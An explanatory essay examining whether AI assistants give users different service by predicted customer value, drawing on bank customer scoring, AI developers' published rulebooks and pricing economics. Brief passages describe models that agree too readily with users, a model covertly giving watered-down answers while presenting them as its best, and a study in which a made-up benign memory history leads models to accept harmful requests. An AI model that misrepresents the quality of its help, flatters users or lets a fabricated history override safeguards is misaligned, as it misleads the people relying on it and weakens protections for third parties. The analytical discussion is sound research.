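# Do AI assistants treat users differently according to their predicted value?

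## Assistants, customer scores and the ways users can be treated differently

AI assistants such as ChatGPT are language models that companies deploy to answer questions or carry out tasks. They increasingly have information about the user, including a name, a job, a subscription and years of earlier conversations. An assistant, or the product around it, could therefore serve two people differently when they make the same request. Long before chatbots, banks and retailers ranked customers by expected profit and had their staff serve them differently. Researchers only partly know whether assistants do the same. They have tested assistants a good deal for differences by gender, race, education and apparent wealth, but very little for differences by predicted value to the company.

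OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 post about ChatGPT's memory feature, shows two answers to a user asking what they would need to buy to use TTL (through-the-lens metering, which sets a flash's strength automatically) with their underwater photography setup. Without memory, ChatGPT gave a general shopping list and told the user to check that the camera, housing and flash were compatible. With memory, it identified the user's Sony camera and underwater housing, named a specific flash trigger, and warned that probably no single trigger would work with both of the user's flashes. OpenAI presents these as before and after for one user, but a newcomer and a long-standing customer would see much the same contrast, and the newcomer would not know that a clearly better answer existed.

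Two answers can differ for several reasons, including memory and chance. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and the product draws from them, so even one person sending the same request twice can get two different replies. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, discusses a request for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose the model picked each reading half the time, whoever asked. If a woman and a man each sent the request, a quarter of the time she would get the teaching projects and he would get the engineering ones, which would look like a stereotype even though their names had no effect. In another quarter of cases the reverse would happen. A pair of screenshots therefore proves very little about whether the name mattered. In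 the study's real trials, the mix did shift with the user's name, but the difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some" in the request.

The remaining causes have more to do with the user or the account. One user may have stated a preference in an earlier conversation, such as being vegetarian, which the assistant now treats as part of the request. The assistant may have inferred a trait that the user never mentioned as relevant, for example from several questions about night shifts on a hospital ward. The two people may be on different plans. In October 2026, according to News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026), OpenAI began giving subscribers on Plus and more expensive plans a model called GPT-6 Sol, and people on the Free and Go plans one called GPT-6 Luna. A router, which is software that chooses the model or the amount of computation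 for each request, may have handled the two questions differently. Or the company may be running an experiment in which a random half of its users get a new version for a few weeks.

Differential treatment is a difference in service for the same request that arises from who the user is, or who the system takes them to be. It includes differences caused by an inferred trait, but not those caused by chance or random experiments. A router that uses only a question's difficulty should handle identical questions the same way, but one that uses account information may not. Paid plans are harder to classify because the purchase changes the service, but the people who can't afford it are not a random sample of users.

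### Where information about the user gets in

A deployed assistant consists of a model and a surrounding system, which is everything else in the product, including the system prompt (standing instructions that the company places before the conversation), the memory, the router, the usage limits and any advertising. The model itself stores nothing about a user between conversations, but the surrounding system can still use facts about the user to change the result. It can add them to the text that the model processes before answering, or it can act on them without passing them to the model, by choosing a smaller model or cutting the user off at a limit. An outsider who sees only the answer will struggle to tell which of the two happened.

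The most obvious source of information about a user is the user's own messages. A person who asks for help with a CV gives the assistant a name, a work history and probably an address. Memory keeps such details for later chats. Eloundou and colleagues reported in 2024 that ChatGPT had access to the user's name in roughly 15% of a user's chats, and that the name was the most common stored memory. The range of inputs has grown a great deal since then. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions (a profile that users can write about themselves), uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. An inbox can contain receipts, hotel bookings and payslips, so it may reveal far more about a person's spending than they would type into a chat.

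Dash (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them without the user asking. About 28% contained personal data under European data-protection law, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user.

Account records and usage history can reach the model too. In May 2025 the programmer Simon Willison asked ChatGPT to print, word for word, the background text it had received about him. *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025) quotes the parts that listed his plan (Plus), the age of his account (237 weeks), his active days in the past week and month, his average message length, and the share of his past conversations that had gone to each model. The text also included quality ratings for his last 121 messages, with 30 rated "good interaction quality" and 9 rated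 "bad". The full version, which he posted as simonw (2025), also describes him as a software engineer and an entrepreneur with a subscription product who lives in Half Moon Bay, California.

This text came from the model, not from OpenAI's documentation, and it reflects the memory system of early 2025, which OpenAI has since rebuilt. The list includes occupation, which researchers usually use to signal socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position, when they test assistants. It also includes days active and account age, which an analyst would look at first to predict whether a subscriber is about to leave. But the list contains no such prediction, and no estimate of what Willison is worth to OpenAI. It shows that the model had data that could be used for a customer score, but not that anyone had computed one.

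### What a customer is worth

Customer lifetime value is the profit a company expects from a customer over the whole relationship. Churn risk is the predicted probability that the customer will stop using or paying for the service in a given period, such as a month. Simple arithmetic connects them. Take a subscriber who brings in $20 a month after costs and has a 95% chance of staying from each month to the next. The company expects $20 in the first month, $19 in the second (20 × 0.95), $18.05 in the third, and so on. The whole series adds up to the monthly margin divided by the monthly churn:

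20 + 20(0.95) + 20(0.95)² + … = 20 / (1 − 0.95) = 20 / 0.05 = $400

At 90% retention the same sum is 20 / 0.10 = $200, so raising retention from 90% to 95% doubles the customer's value. These figures don't discount future money. Discounting it by 1% a month lowers them to about $337 at 95% retention and $184 at 90%.

The $20 here is margin, not the subscription price. Every answer uses computing power, so a heavy user on a flat monthly fee may be very unlikely to leave and still be worth little, or even lose the company money. The commercial case for serving someone better depends on how much the improvement would raise their lifetime value, not on how high that value already is. Extra effort brings no return from a subscriber worth $400 who will stay regardless, but it might from one worth $200 who is thinking of leaving. A company that set out to use these numbers could therefore end up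 favouring either its most loyal users or its least loyal ones, and anyone testing for the effect has to decide which to look for.

### Customer scores before chatbots

Companies have ranked their customers like this for decades. #REPRESENT's *Secret Surveillance Scoring* (2019) is a petition to the US Federal Trade Commission from a Californian consumer-advocacy project. It describes customer value scores, which put a monetary figure on each person or household, and churn scores, which predict which customers will leave. The petition is advocacy, and much of its evidence on call centres comes from a 2018 *Wall Street Journal* article, but the people the *Journal* interviewed were candid. The chief executive of Kustomer, a customer-service platform, said a company might want to move an angry shopper with a high lifetime value up the queue. Zeta Global, a data firm, scored people partly on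 how often they had phoned customer service and whether they had browsed a competitor's website, and advised clients on which customers to answer sooner.

Californian banks provide a well-documented early case. In the autumn of 2000 Wells Fargo planned to sort its customers in the state into four groups by annual profit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *System Lets Banks Identify Most Profitable Customers* (2000). The 4% who each brought in more than $1,000 a year would be labelled "outstanding", and the 38% who lost the bank money would be labelled "potential". The bank calculated each customer's profit by adding up fees, interest and earnings on deposits, then subtracting the cost of serving them, which was higher for those who visited branches than for those who banked online. Employees would see the label on their screens whenever the customer called or came in. Bank of America was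 about to route calls from its "plus" customers to specially trained problem-solvers.

Wells Fargo measured only the current profit from each customer and did not forecast how long they would stay. Wachovia, a bank in the south-eastern United States, also forecast future profitability. American Banker's *Wachovia Recasts Sales Force to Exploit Best Clients* describes a grid of current against future profitability, with a different mix of staff for each cell.

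Chatbots have since taken over a lot of this work. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Chatbots in consumer finance* found that all ten of the country's largest commercial banks used them, in large part to cut the cost of human agents.

### Access, quality, recommendations and tone

"Better service" from an assistant covers several things, as it did at those banks. The easiest to see is access, meaning which models a person can use, how much they can use them, and whether a human is available when the assistant fails. OpenAI offers its GPT-6 Pro option in ChatGPT on the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, and sets usage allowances by plan. *Chatbots make even VIPs feel like "just another customer"* (Kragh, 2025) reports that hotels and airlines list round-the-clock human support among the perks for their best customers.

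Answer quality is how accurate, complete and clear a reply is. Two people with the same model and the same allowance could still get answers of different quality, and a pricing page would not show the difference.

Recommendations can differ in content between users while their quality stays the same. #REPRESENT cites a 2014 study by researchers at Northeastern University, which found that Expedia and Hotels.com steered some users towards more expensive hotels. Every hotel on such a list may be real, available and well described, so a grader checking for accuracy would pass the list even though the user would pay more. A study that finds equal quality across groups therefore has not ruled out steering.

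Users can also be treated differently in tone, which here includes whether the assistant refuses a request. National City Bank in Ohio worried that tellers might subconsciously show less respect to customers with low scores, so it let them see only the high ones. Tone can also be the only difference. The research that Kragh describes, with more than 4,000 participants, found that calling a chatbot "premium" or "personalized" could reduce customers' dislike of it by up to a third. Refusal is not quite the same kind of difference as politeness, since a user whose request is declined gets nothing. Eloundou and colleagues measured refusals separately from their quality ratings.

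All four concern what Eloundou and colleagues call first-person fairness, which is fairness towards the person using the assistant. Most earlier research on fairness in algorithms concerned third-person fairness, towards people whom a system ranks or judges in loan applications, criminal sentencing or hiring. A job applicant has a third-person claim to fairness when a manager uses an assistant to screen CVs, and a first-person claim when using the same assistant to write one. Eloundou and colleagues applied the idea to gender and race, as signalled by users' names, but it can easily be extended to someone who gets a less thorough answer because a model predicts they will cancel their subscription.

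### Inferring, acting and intending

Dash's figures concern what ChatGPT stored, and a system can store an inferred trait without ever using it in an answer. In Willison's case, a stored fact visibly changed the output. He asked ChatGPT to dress his dog in a pelican costume, and the picture came back with a large sign he had not asked for, reading "Half Moon Bay", a place he had mentioned in other chats. The influence is usually harder to see, and OpenAI warns that the list of sources it may show under a personalised reply might not include every factor that shaped it.

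Differences in treatment can be intended or unintended. OpenAI decided to give Plus subscribers a different model from free users, but an assistant can learn from its training data to offer women teaching projects and men engineering ones without anyone deciding that it should. National City's managers were guarding against the same sort of thing in people, a difference in manner that the bank had not ordered and did not want. An intended difference may be recorded in a price list or a line of code, if the company lets anyone look. Finding unintended differences takes testing, because no policy document describes them.

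A user's demographic group and wealth are only proxies for their predicted value, and in the old bank scores the connection could be loose. Bank Director's *Sizing Up the Customer* (2011) notes that a very rich person with a single deposit account could count as unprofitable, while someone on a moderate income with a mortgage, a car loan and a credit card counted as profitable. At Wachovia, retirees living on a healthy fixed income were typical of customers whose profitability was high but declining, and the bank assigned them to personal bankers or the call centre. Less profitable customers with better prospects got personal financial advisers as well. There is still some connection between wealth and predicted value. According to #REPRESENT, Affinitiv, which scored customers for car dealers, used postal codes, which can stand in for income. But if an assistant suggests a more expensive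 hotel to a lawyer than to a cleaner, that is evidence of different treatment by apparent income rather than by predicted value, because the cleaner may have paid for the top plan for three years and the lawyer may be about to cancel.

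## The case for giving every user the same quality of answer

On a strict view of first-person fairness, neither the lawyer's income nor the cleaner's three years of payments should change how good an answer either of them gets. People who hold this view can still accept that companies give some customers better service, such as hotel suites or early boarding on flights. But an assistant gives advice, and they think advice that gets worse when the person asking is worth less to the adviser is defective in a way that a smaller hotel room is not.

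### What has to be equal

Two answers can be worded differently and be equally good. Suppose a nurse and a cleaner each ask whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets. The nurse's answer can name classes of drugs where the cleaner's uses everyday words. But both people need to know that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and interfere with some of the tablets, and that a pharmacist can check the combination. If the cleaner's answer is simpler because it leaves out the interaction, it is a worse answer.

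An assistant can adapt the wording, length and difficulty of its answers to the reader, but the answers must be equally accurate and complete for every user. A complete answer contains what the person needs for the decision at hand. The assistant must also put the same effort into computation, searching and checking for every user, and be equally faithful to the aim each user stated. For example, an accurate list of expensive hotels doesn't help someone who asked for a cheap one.

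Because replies vary by chance, the equality has to hold on average. Write Q for the quality of a reply, r for the request, and v and v′ for two values of some fact about the user, such as two incomes or two churn scores. The condition is that expected quality is the same:

E[Q | r, v] = E[Q | r, v′], whenever the fact has no bearing on the request.

An average can hide serious errors, so the same condition should hold for their rate. The main difficulty is deciding which facts about a user are relevant to a request. Pregnancy is relevant to a question about medicines, and income to a question about mortgages. The case of predicted customer value is unusually clear, because it is hard to think of a request whose best answer depends on it. Even the best answer to "should I cancel my subscription?" depends on how much the person uses it, not on how likely the company thinks they are to leave.

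Giving users the same quality of answer is easiest to defend when they are on the same plan, because they have bought the same thing. A stricter egalitarian would also object to selling better answers at a higher price, but the arguments below don't depend on that objection.

### Advice that nobody can compare

People often consult an assistant because they can't judge the matter themselves. Someone who asks whether a clause in a tenancy agreement is enforceable lacks the knowledge to check the answer, so they mostly act on it as given. That is reasonable if the answer depends only on the question, the facts and what they are trying to do. If it also depends on how much the company expects to earn from them, they are mistaken about what they are relying on. A company that invites people to consult its product in this way has a duty to answer with the same care however much each customer is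 worth to it.

The argument for equal quality allows open limits on how much help someone gets, but rules out hidden reductions in how good the help is. This answers the objection that human advisers routinely ration their help, as Wachovia's did. A client who pays a solicitor for one hour knows the limit, and the solicitor still shouldn't be careless during that hour. The argument has a great deal of force for questions about health, law and money, but little for a limerick in a birthday card.

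Users also can't easily tell if they are getting worse answers than other people. A bank customer knows when they are on hold, and two friends can compare what they paid for a flight. Answers are much harder to compare, because they vary by chance and few people see the reply a stranger got to the same question.

If an assistant mentions a tax relief in 90% of its answers to eligible customers with high scores, but in only 70% of its answers to equally eligible customers with low scores, then 30 out of 100 low-scoring customers don't hear about the relief. About 10 of them would have missed it even at the 90% rate, and the other 20 miss it because of their scores. Most of the 30 won't know they missed anything, and none can tell whether their score was the reason.

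The usual remedies work less well when users can't tell that they got a worse answer. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public rulebook for its models, gives outside developers "broad latitude" on the ground that those who restrict their users too much will lose out in an open market. Competition can discourage restrictions that users notice, but it can't do much about an answer that leaves out a tax relief the user has never heard of. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* suggests that once a company publishes such a rulebook, users can report behaviour that departs from it. That works for an improper refusal, but users can't report an omission they don't notice. If users can't police the difference in quality, the company has to rule it out in advance, or somebody has to test for it by sending the same request many times under different identities.

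Much of this argument depends on secrecy. It would be much weaker against a company that openly told low-scoring customers they would get a less thorough answer, though that company would still have to address the point about reliance.

### Who loses most from a worse answer

The harm from a mistake depends on whether anyone catches it. Suppose a cut in effort raises the share of answers with a serious error from 5% to 10%. Per 100 answers, a user whose accountant catches nine errors in ten is left with an extra 0.5 uncorrected errors, while a user with no accountant is left with an extra 5. The second user gets ten times as many extra uncorrected errors from the same drop in quality, and may also find it harder to recover from each one.

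A company that closely followed predictions of which customers will leave could put less effort into answers for the users who depend on its assistant most, because a customer with nowhere else to go will probably stay anyway. This is an inference from the incentive, not a finding about any product. The opposite could also happen, since people short of money may be quick to cancel a subscription and so attract more effort. Researchers have measured worse answers for some disadvantaged groups, but a gap by education or language background is not evidence of a gap by how likely users are to leave.

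If mistakes hurt people with few alternatives most, that alone could justify giving them better answers than everyone else. Anthropic researchers studying how twelve leading models handle conflicts between values used a similar dilemma about whether an internet company should charge low-income rural communities less than wealthy urban ones. They held that there was no objectively correct answer. Someone who favours equal quality can accept the lower price and still insist that the connection work equally well in both places. For an assistant, that would mean giving poorer users cheap or free access and the same quality of answer as everyone else. Someone who gives strict priority to the worst off could reasonably reject this compromise.

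### Information given for one purpose

A user who has just lost their job may tell an assistant this to get help with a CV. That information would also help predict whether they will cancel their subscription next month. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which she set out in 2004, is the best-known account of what would be wrong with using it that way. On her theory, privacy depends on whether information moves according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it, rather than on whether it stays secret. Patients expect a doctor to pass their symptoms to a specialist, but would object if the doctor passed them to an employer.

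In the developed version of the theory, a flow of information has a subject, a sender, a recipient, a type of content and terms on which it passes. The job-loss example is tricky because only the terms change. The user sends the same fact about themselves to the same company, but they shared it so that the company's product could help them, and the company now uses it to decide how much help they are worth. The argument is that this second use breaks the terms on which the user shared the fact, and that it also damages the setting, since people who suspect it will hold back facts the assistant needs.

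Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2026 requires "contextual integrity" when a model draws on memories. In the example given, a woman once told the model that she was pregnant, and a draft to her colleagues must not reveal it. This protects her against other people learning of the pregnancy, but it doesn't address the worry about customer scoring, which concerns the company that already has the information.

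Contextual integrity is an argument against only one route to unequal answers, the reuse of what people say in conversation. A score built only from payment dates and plan changes would be harder to fault, because customers expect a company to study its own sales. Norms for assistants are also new, and a company could say that its users now expect it to analyse everything. Nissenbaum's theory allows new practices that serve the purposes of the setting, but it isn't obvious how a less careful answer would serve someone asking for advice.

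### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced on 29 October 2026 that the company had reorganised the rulebook around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Each rule has a level of authority. Nobody in a conversation can override a "root" rule, a user can explicitly switch off a "user" rule, and context alone, such as a user's history, can override a "guideline".

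OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, from March 2026, contains the most relevant promise. Under the heading "No other objectives", it describes a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. The company also promises not to put system messages in ChatGPT that intentionally compromise objectivity. (Its promises about advertising are separate.) An instruction to take less care over customers with low lifetime value would be very hard to reconcile with these commitments. An unintended difference learned in training would not literally break them, because they are promises about intentions.

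OpenAI also limits what a model may do with a guess about the user. Objectivity remains a default, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A user can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one because it thinks they would like to hear it. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese comparison of the new text with the August version, adds that models must distinguish what users said from what the model inferred. In one example, a user who once asked for help resisting impulse orders of sweets now wants a lava cake. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception, and both ordering the cake straight away and flatly refusing count as violations. This comes close to the loyalty condition, since the user's own aims determine what the model should do.

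Cornelißen also reports that users should never have to wonder whether they would have received a better answer without personalisation, and that the model should answer questions about its use of context fully and correctly. This rule does not require equal quality between users, because the comparison is between one user's answer with memory and the same user's answer without it. An assistant could give everybody at least the generic answer, give favoured customers a much better one, and still comply.

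In the fairness section of its 2025 rulebook, OpenAI also told the assistant to disregard irrelevant context and treat similar requests alike. One of the rulebook's highest-level commitments for ChatGPT was that personalisation should never override anything ranked above a guideline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found those high-level commitments unchanged in the new version. In the 2025 text, OpenAI encouraged outside developers to follow them but did not require it. It also acknowledged there that users may not know about a developer's instructions and that users and developers may have different goals. A shop that builds its own assistant on an OpenAI model could put a customer score in those instructions, and the customer would have no way to see it.

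### What Anthropic has promised, and what both companies leave out

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its assistant Claude is less a set of rules than a description of the character the company hopes Claude will have, a contrast that Mowshowitz thinks has widened. It addresses weaker help more directly than OpenAI's promises do. Claude may decline a task or do only part of it, but it shouldn't give a watered-down result while pretending otherwise, which Anthropic considers a form of dishonesty. OpenAI's 2025 Spec comes nearest to this with an instruction to be explicit when the assistant can't fulfil a request. The other near equivalent is a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", which OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists as an August addition.

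Anthropic also sets limits on the businesses that deploy Claude. They may restrict what it does for users, but they may not turn it against users' basic interests. By default, Claude should tell people what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere. It should not aim for engagement or dependence for their own sake. When it advises people, it should not give Anthropic's interests special weight, apart from avoiding harm to the company. It should also refuse to engage in illegal discrimination against users based on protected characteristics, which include race and sex but not how likely a customer is to renew.

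The constitution contains no rule about customer lifetime value or churn risk, and neither 日本時事新聞 nor Cornelißen reports one in the new Model Spec. General rules would still forbid the most blatant cases. If a business told Claude to give low-scoring customers poor answers and present them as its best, Claude would have to refuse. An instruction to keep those customers' answers short is harder to classify, because businesses may legitimately ask for brevity and a short answer can omit the tax relief without being dishonest.

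Both documents also govern the model, but much of the unequal treatment could happen in the system around it. If a router sent low-scoring customers to a smaller model, that model could do its best for each of them without breaking any rule of conduct. The 2025 Spec describes a similar but harmless case, in which ChatGPT drops part of a very long conversation before the model sees it, and the user may not know. The promises are also statements of intent. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

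### People with different needs

The hardest objection is that an answer may be good or bad only for a particular reader. *Personalized Reasoning* (2025), a paper on how language models adapt to individuals, describes two medical trainees, one who learns best from clinical analogies and another who needs formal definitions. A model that gives both the same explanation can score well on a benchmark and still fail one of them. On this view, a rule of equal quality is a bad rule if it means the same text for everyone. It could instead mean serving each person as well as possible, but that requires the assistant to find out who they are and treat them differently.

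Defenders of equal quality want answers to meet each person's need equally well, even if the answers differ. Two trainees with different learning styles, for example, should both end up able to diagnose the same patient. On this view, the assistant may use a fact about someone if it changes what a good answer would be, but not if it only changes how much a good answer is worth to the company. The assistant may therefore adapt to a user's learning style, but not to how likely they are to stop using the product. Age can also change what a good answer would be, so OpenAI can have extra rules for teenagers without treating them as lesser customers.

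Newcomers are a harder case for equal quality. *Personalized Reasoning* points out that an assistant often has no history to work from, because the user is new or has kept their data private, and that people often can't articulate what they need. A long-standing customer who asks about their camera will then get a better answer than a newcomer, even though nobody has slighted the newcomer. Equal effort would at least require the assistant to ask the newcomer which camera they own. But it can't make up for years of conversation, so a defender of equal quality has to either accept that gap or tell the assistant to ignore things that long-standing users want it to remember.

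Adapting answers to users' needs can also make it seem justified to serve some people worse. An assistant might guess from a few spelling mistakes that someone wants a simple answer, and drop the warning about blood pressure tablets to keep it short. Asking first would help, as OpenAI's lava-cake rule suggests, though few people would know to say that they wanted the warning. A plain 200-word answer can't hold everything in a technical one of 900 words. The equal-quality view requires the assistant to choose what to cut based on what this reader could safely do without. The two texts will differ whether or not it does this, so a tester has to look at what readers decide after reading them.

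## The case for treating users differently

People defend treating users differently with three arguments: good help depends on who is asking, some users need different safeguards, and charging more to people who will pay more can fund service for people who pay little or nothing. Only the third argument concerns a user's value to the company.

### Adapting the answer to the person

Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that assistants give one-size-fits-all answers because of how they are trained. Companies usually show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and fit a single score to everyone's choices. If 60% of these raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, the score rewards directness, and the 40% get an assistant suited to the majority. Gârbacea wants assistants to learn each person's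 preferences instead, within safety limits that apply to everyone, and argues that the majority would lose nothing. On this view, medical explanations should vary with the patient's reading level, and financial advice with the person's circumstances.

There is also evidence that identical advice is less safe for some people than for others. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, put health and finance questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without saying who was asking. Professionals in the two fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients, the most vulnerable of whom had several compounding problems, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. Another model then scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7, both with and without a profile. The answers scored about 5 ("safe") without a profile, 5 or 6 for the least vulnerable clients, and 3 ("somewhat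 unsafe") for the most vulnerable. To take an invented case, advice to put every spare dollar towards a credit card suits someone with savings, but could leave someone with no savings unable to pay the rent.

The researchers didn't formally validate the scoring model against human experts, and they advise caution about the exact numbers, but the pattern held for all three assistants and both subjects. They also tried adding up to five facts about the client to the question, choosing either the facts that professionals thought most relevant to safety or those that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention. Neither set fully closed the gap. This is a reason to let assistants use memory, and perhaps inference, as well as the message itself, to give vulnerable people safer advice.

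*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Eight models that handle both images and text scored higher on all five of its measures of personalised safety when they were told the user's background. Personalisation is itself one of those measures, so some of the improvement follows from how the paper measured safety.

The main objection is that an assistant with a profile of its user may use it badly. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes assistants that bring up personal facts where they don't belong, narrow the range of what they offer, and agree too readily with the user. The paper presents this as a shift from informing people towards satisfying them. A user whose assistant has learned their politics might then hear fewer opposing views and rate the answers more highly.

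Adapting to users justifies some differences that they can't see. A good doctor, for example, uses simpler words with some patients without announcing it. But such differences are justified because they help the user, and a wrong guess doesn't. An assistant that silently assumes a tight budget may never mention the option the person would have chosen. Gârbacea also appeals to people's right to define their own preferences, and recommends that assistants ask clarifying questions and present options. This favours adaptations that users can discover and correct. The argument for adaptation doesn't support using a churn score, because the score carries no information about what the user needs.

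### Different safeguards for different people

Few people would want a fourteen-year-old and a forty-year-old to get the same answer to a question about extreme dieting. Requests that touch on dangerous capabilities raise a different problem, because the potential victims are third parties who may never have used the assistant. A question about how a virus spreads between cells may come from a vaccine researcher or, very rarely, from someone who wants to build a weapon. The user's claim to equal treatment then has to be weighed against other people's claim to safety. A company could give fuller help to researchers whose employers have vouched for them. Someone who believes users should get equal quality can accept this, because who is asking is relevant to the request. Companies already predict users' ages and check who may use some capabilities.

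But the system usually has to predict which users are dangerous or underage. Suppose 100 users in a million intend serious harm. A classifier that catches 99 of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will also flag 9,999 innocent people. Predicting age is easier because minors are much more common. If 100,000 of the million are under 18, a classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of adults will flag 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults. A third of the people under teenage restrictions would still be adults.

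Assistants can also guess wrongly in a user's favor. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) describes how a user's history can lead a model to treat a plainly harmful request as legitimate. Its benchmark gives an assistant the memory of many harmless conversations on a theme, followed by harmful requests worded to fit that user's life. If assistants trust users because of such a history, a patient attacker can make one up, which is easier than faking an employer's confirmation.

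A company has good reason to keep secret what triggers a safeguard, since publishing the signals would help people evade them, but it rarely has good reason to hide that a safeguard applies. If the assistant responded to a flag with a subtly wrong answer instead of a refusal, then in the first example it would mislead 9,999 innocent people in order to mislead 99 dangerous ones. A visible refusal at least lets innocent people prove who they are or look elsewhere.

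### Charging people what they will pay

Assistants are expensive to run, and most users don't pay for them. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million consumer subscribers, or roughly one subscriber for every 18 users (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*). The funding argument is that the company should collect more from users who value the service highly so that it can afford to serve the rest.

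Economists call this price discrimination. *Differential pricing and welfare* (Varian, 2018), a tutorial by Google's chief economist, divides it into three kinds. In personalised pricing, the price depends on the individual. In group pricing, it depends on the customer's group, as with student discounts. In versioning, everyone chooses from the same menu of prices and qualities, as with an assistant's paid plans.

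An example shows why a company might want to sell different versions of an assistant. Suppose each additional customer costs the company nothing extra, and there are two possible customers. Ben, a consultant, would pay up to $60 a month, and Ana, a student, would pay up to $20. At $20 both subscribe and the company takes in $40. At $60 only Ben subscribes, but the company takes in $60, so it charges the higher price and Ana goes without.

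If the company could tell Ana and Ben apart, it would charge each of them their maximum and take $80. If it has to offer both the same price list, Ben will choose the $20 plan. But it can add a weaker version, with no coding tools and a low limit on file sizes. Ana rarely needs coding tools or large files, so the weaker version is still worth $15 to her. Ben needs both for work, so it is worth only $25 to him. If the company charges $15 for it, Ben could buy it and get $10 more in value than he pays. The full version has to give him at least the same gain, so the company can charge at most $50 for it.

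| What the company offers | Ana | Ben | Company takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version at $60 | Gets nothing | Full version, $0 ahead | $60 |
| Personalised prices of $20 and $60 | Full version, $0 ahead | Full version, $0 ahead | $80 |
| Weak version at $15, full version at $50 | Weak version, $0 ahead | Full version, $10 ahead | $65 |

Adding the weak version harms nobody here. Deneckere and McAfee (1996), in *Damaged Goods*, found that this can be true even when a manufacturer deliberately damages part of its output. But the result depends on Ana having had no assistant before. Suppose instead that she would pay up to $40 for the full version. The company would then sell it to both at $40, take in $80, and leave Ben $20 ahead. It could make more by adding a weak version worth $35 to Ana and $36 to Ben. It would charge $35 for the weak version and $59 for the full one, and take in $94.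 Ana would then have a worse assistant, and Ben would be only $1 ahead.

### Why a seller weakens its cheap version

In 1990 IBM released a cheaper version of its laser printer that ran at half the speed. According to the University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017), the two printers were identical except that IBM had added chips to the cheaper one to slow it down. Varian quotes the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who explained in 1849 that railway companies left third-class carriages without roofs because a more comfortable third class would have tempted people who could afford second. A roof would have cost little. Dupuit wrote that poor passengers suffered from this practice, although the companies' aim was only "to frighten the rich".

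Weakening a product doesn't always raise profit. *Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) shows that when two versions cost the same to make, selling the weaker one is unprofitable if every buyer loses the same proportion of the product's value. In the first example, Ana lost 25% of the value and Ben lost 58%, so selling a weaker version raised profit. If each had lost half the value, the weaker version would have been worth $10 to Ana and $30 to Ben. The company could then have charged $10 for it and only $40 for the full version, for a total of $50, which is less than the $60 it could get from Ben alone.

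This suggests that an assistant's provider gains more from limiting features wanted mainly by its best-paying customers than from making the cheap plan's answers generally careless. A wrong answer about tax may well reduce the assistant's value by as large a share for Ana as for Ben. Theory about language models also supports limiting how much customers use. In *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025) conclude that a provider does best by selling budgets of tokens, the small pieces of text in which companies meter use, and letting customers spend them on whatever tasks they like. In the model in an earlier version, *The Economics of Large Language Models* (2025), heavier users also paid higher markups.

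But better answers often do cost more to produce, because they need a larger model or more computation, and McAfee's result doesn't cover that case. Bergemann, Heumann and Wang (2024), in *Screening and Segmenting*, give a formula for it. Let v₁ and v₂ be what low-value and high-value customers would pay for each unit of quality, and a₁ and a₂ their shares of the market. The seller raises the cheap version's quality until one more unit would cost

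v₁ − (v₂ − v₁) × a₂/a₁

Suppose the values are $2 and $3, the two groups are equally large, and the cost of an extra unit of quality rises steadily, reaching $1 at a quality of 1, $2 at 2 and $3 at 3. If quality depended only on its cost and its worth to the user, the low-value group would get 2 units. Under the formula, they get only 2 − (3 − 2) × 1 = 1, while the high-value group gets its full 3. This is because each improvement to the cheap version makes it more tempting to high-value customers, so the company has to cut the price of the expensive version to stop them from switching. If high-value customers were twice as numerous as the others, the formula would give zero and the company would drop the cheap version.

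### When buyers gain from being sorted

A company with data about its customers can also set different prices for different groups. In *The limits of price discrimination*, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015) worked out how this could affect buyers and sellers. They consider a single seller whose product comes in one quality, and measure the buyers' gain as what the product is worth to them minus what they pay. Any way of sorting customers obeys three limits. Buyers can't lose overall, because they can refuse to buy. The seller can't earn less than it would by charging everyone the same price. The buyers' gain plus the seller's profit can't exceed what the product is worth to all the buyers, minus the cost of making it. They show that every outcome within those limits is possible under some way of sorting the customers.

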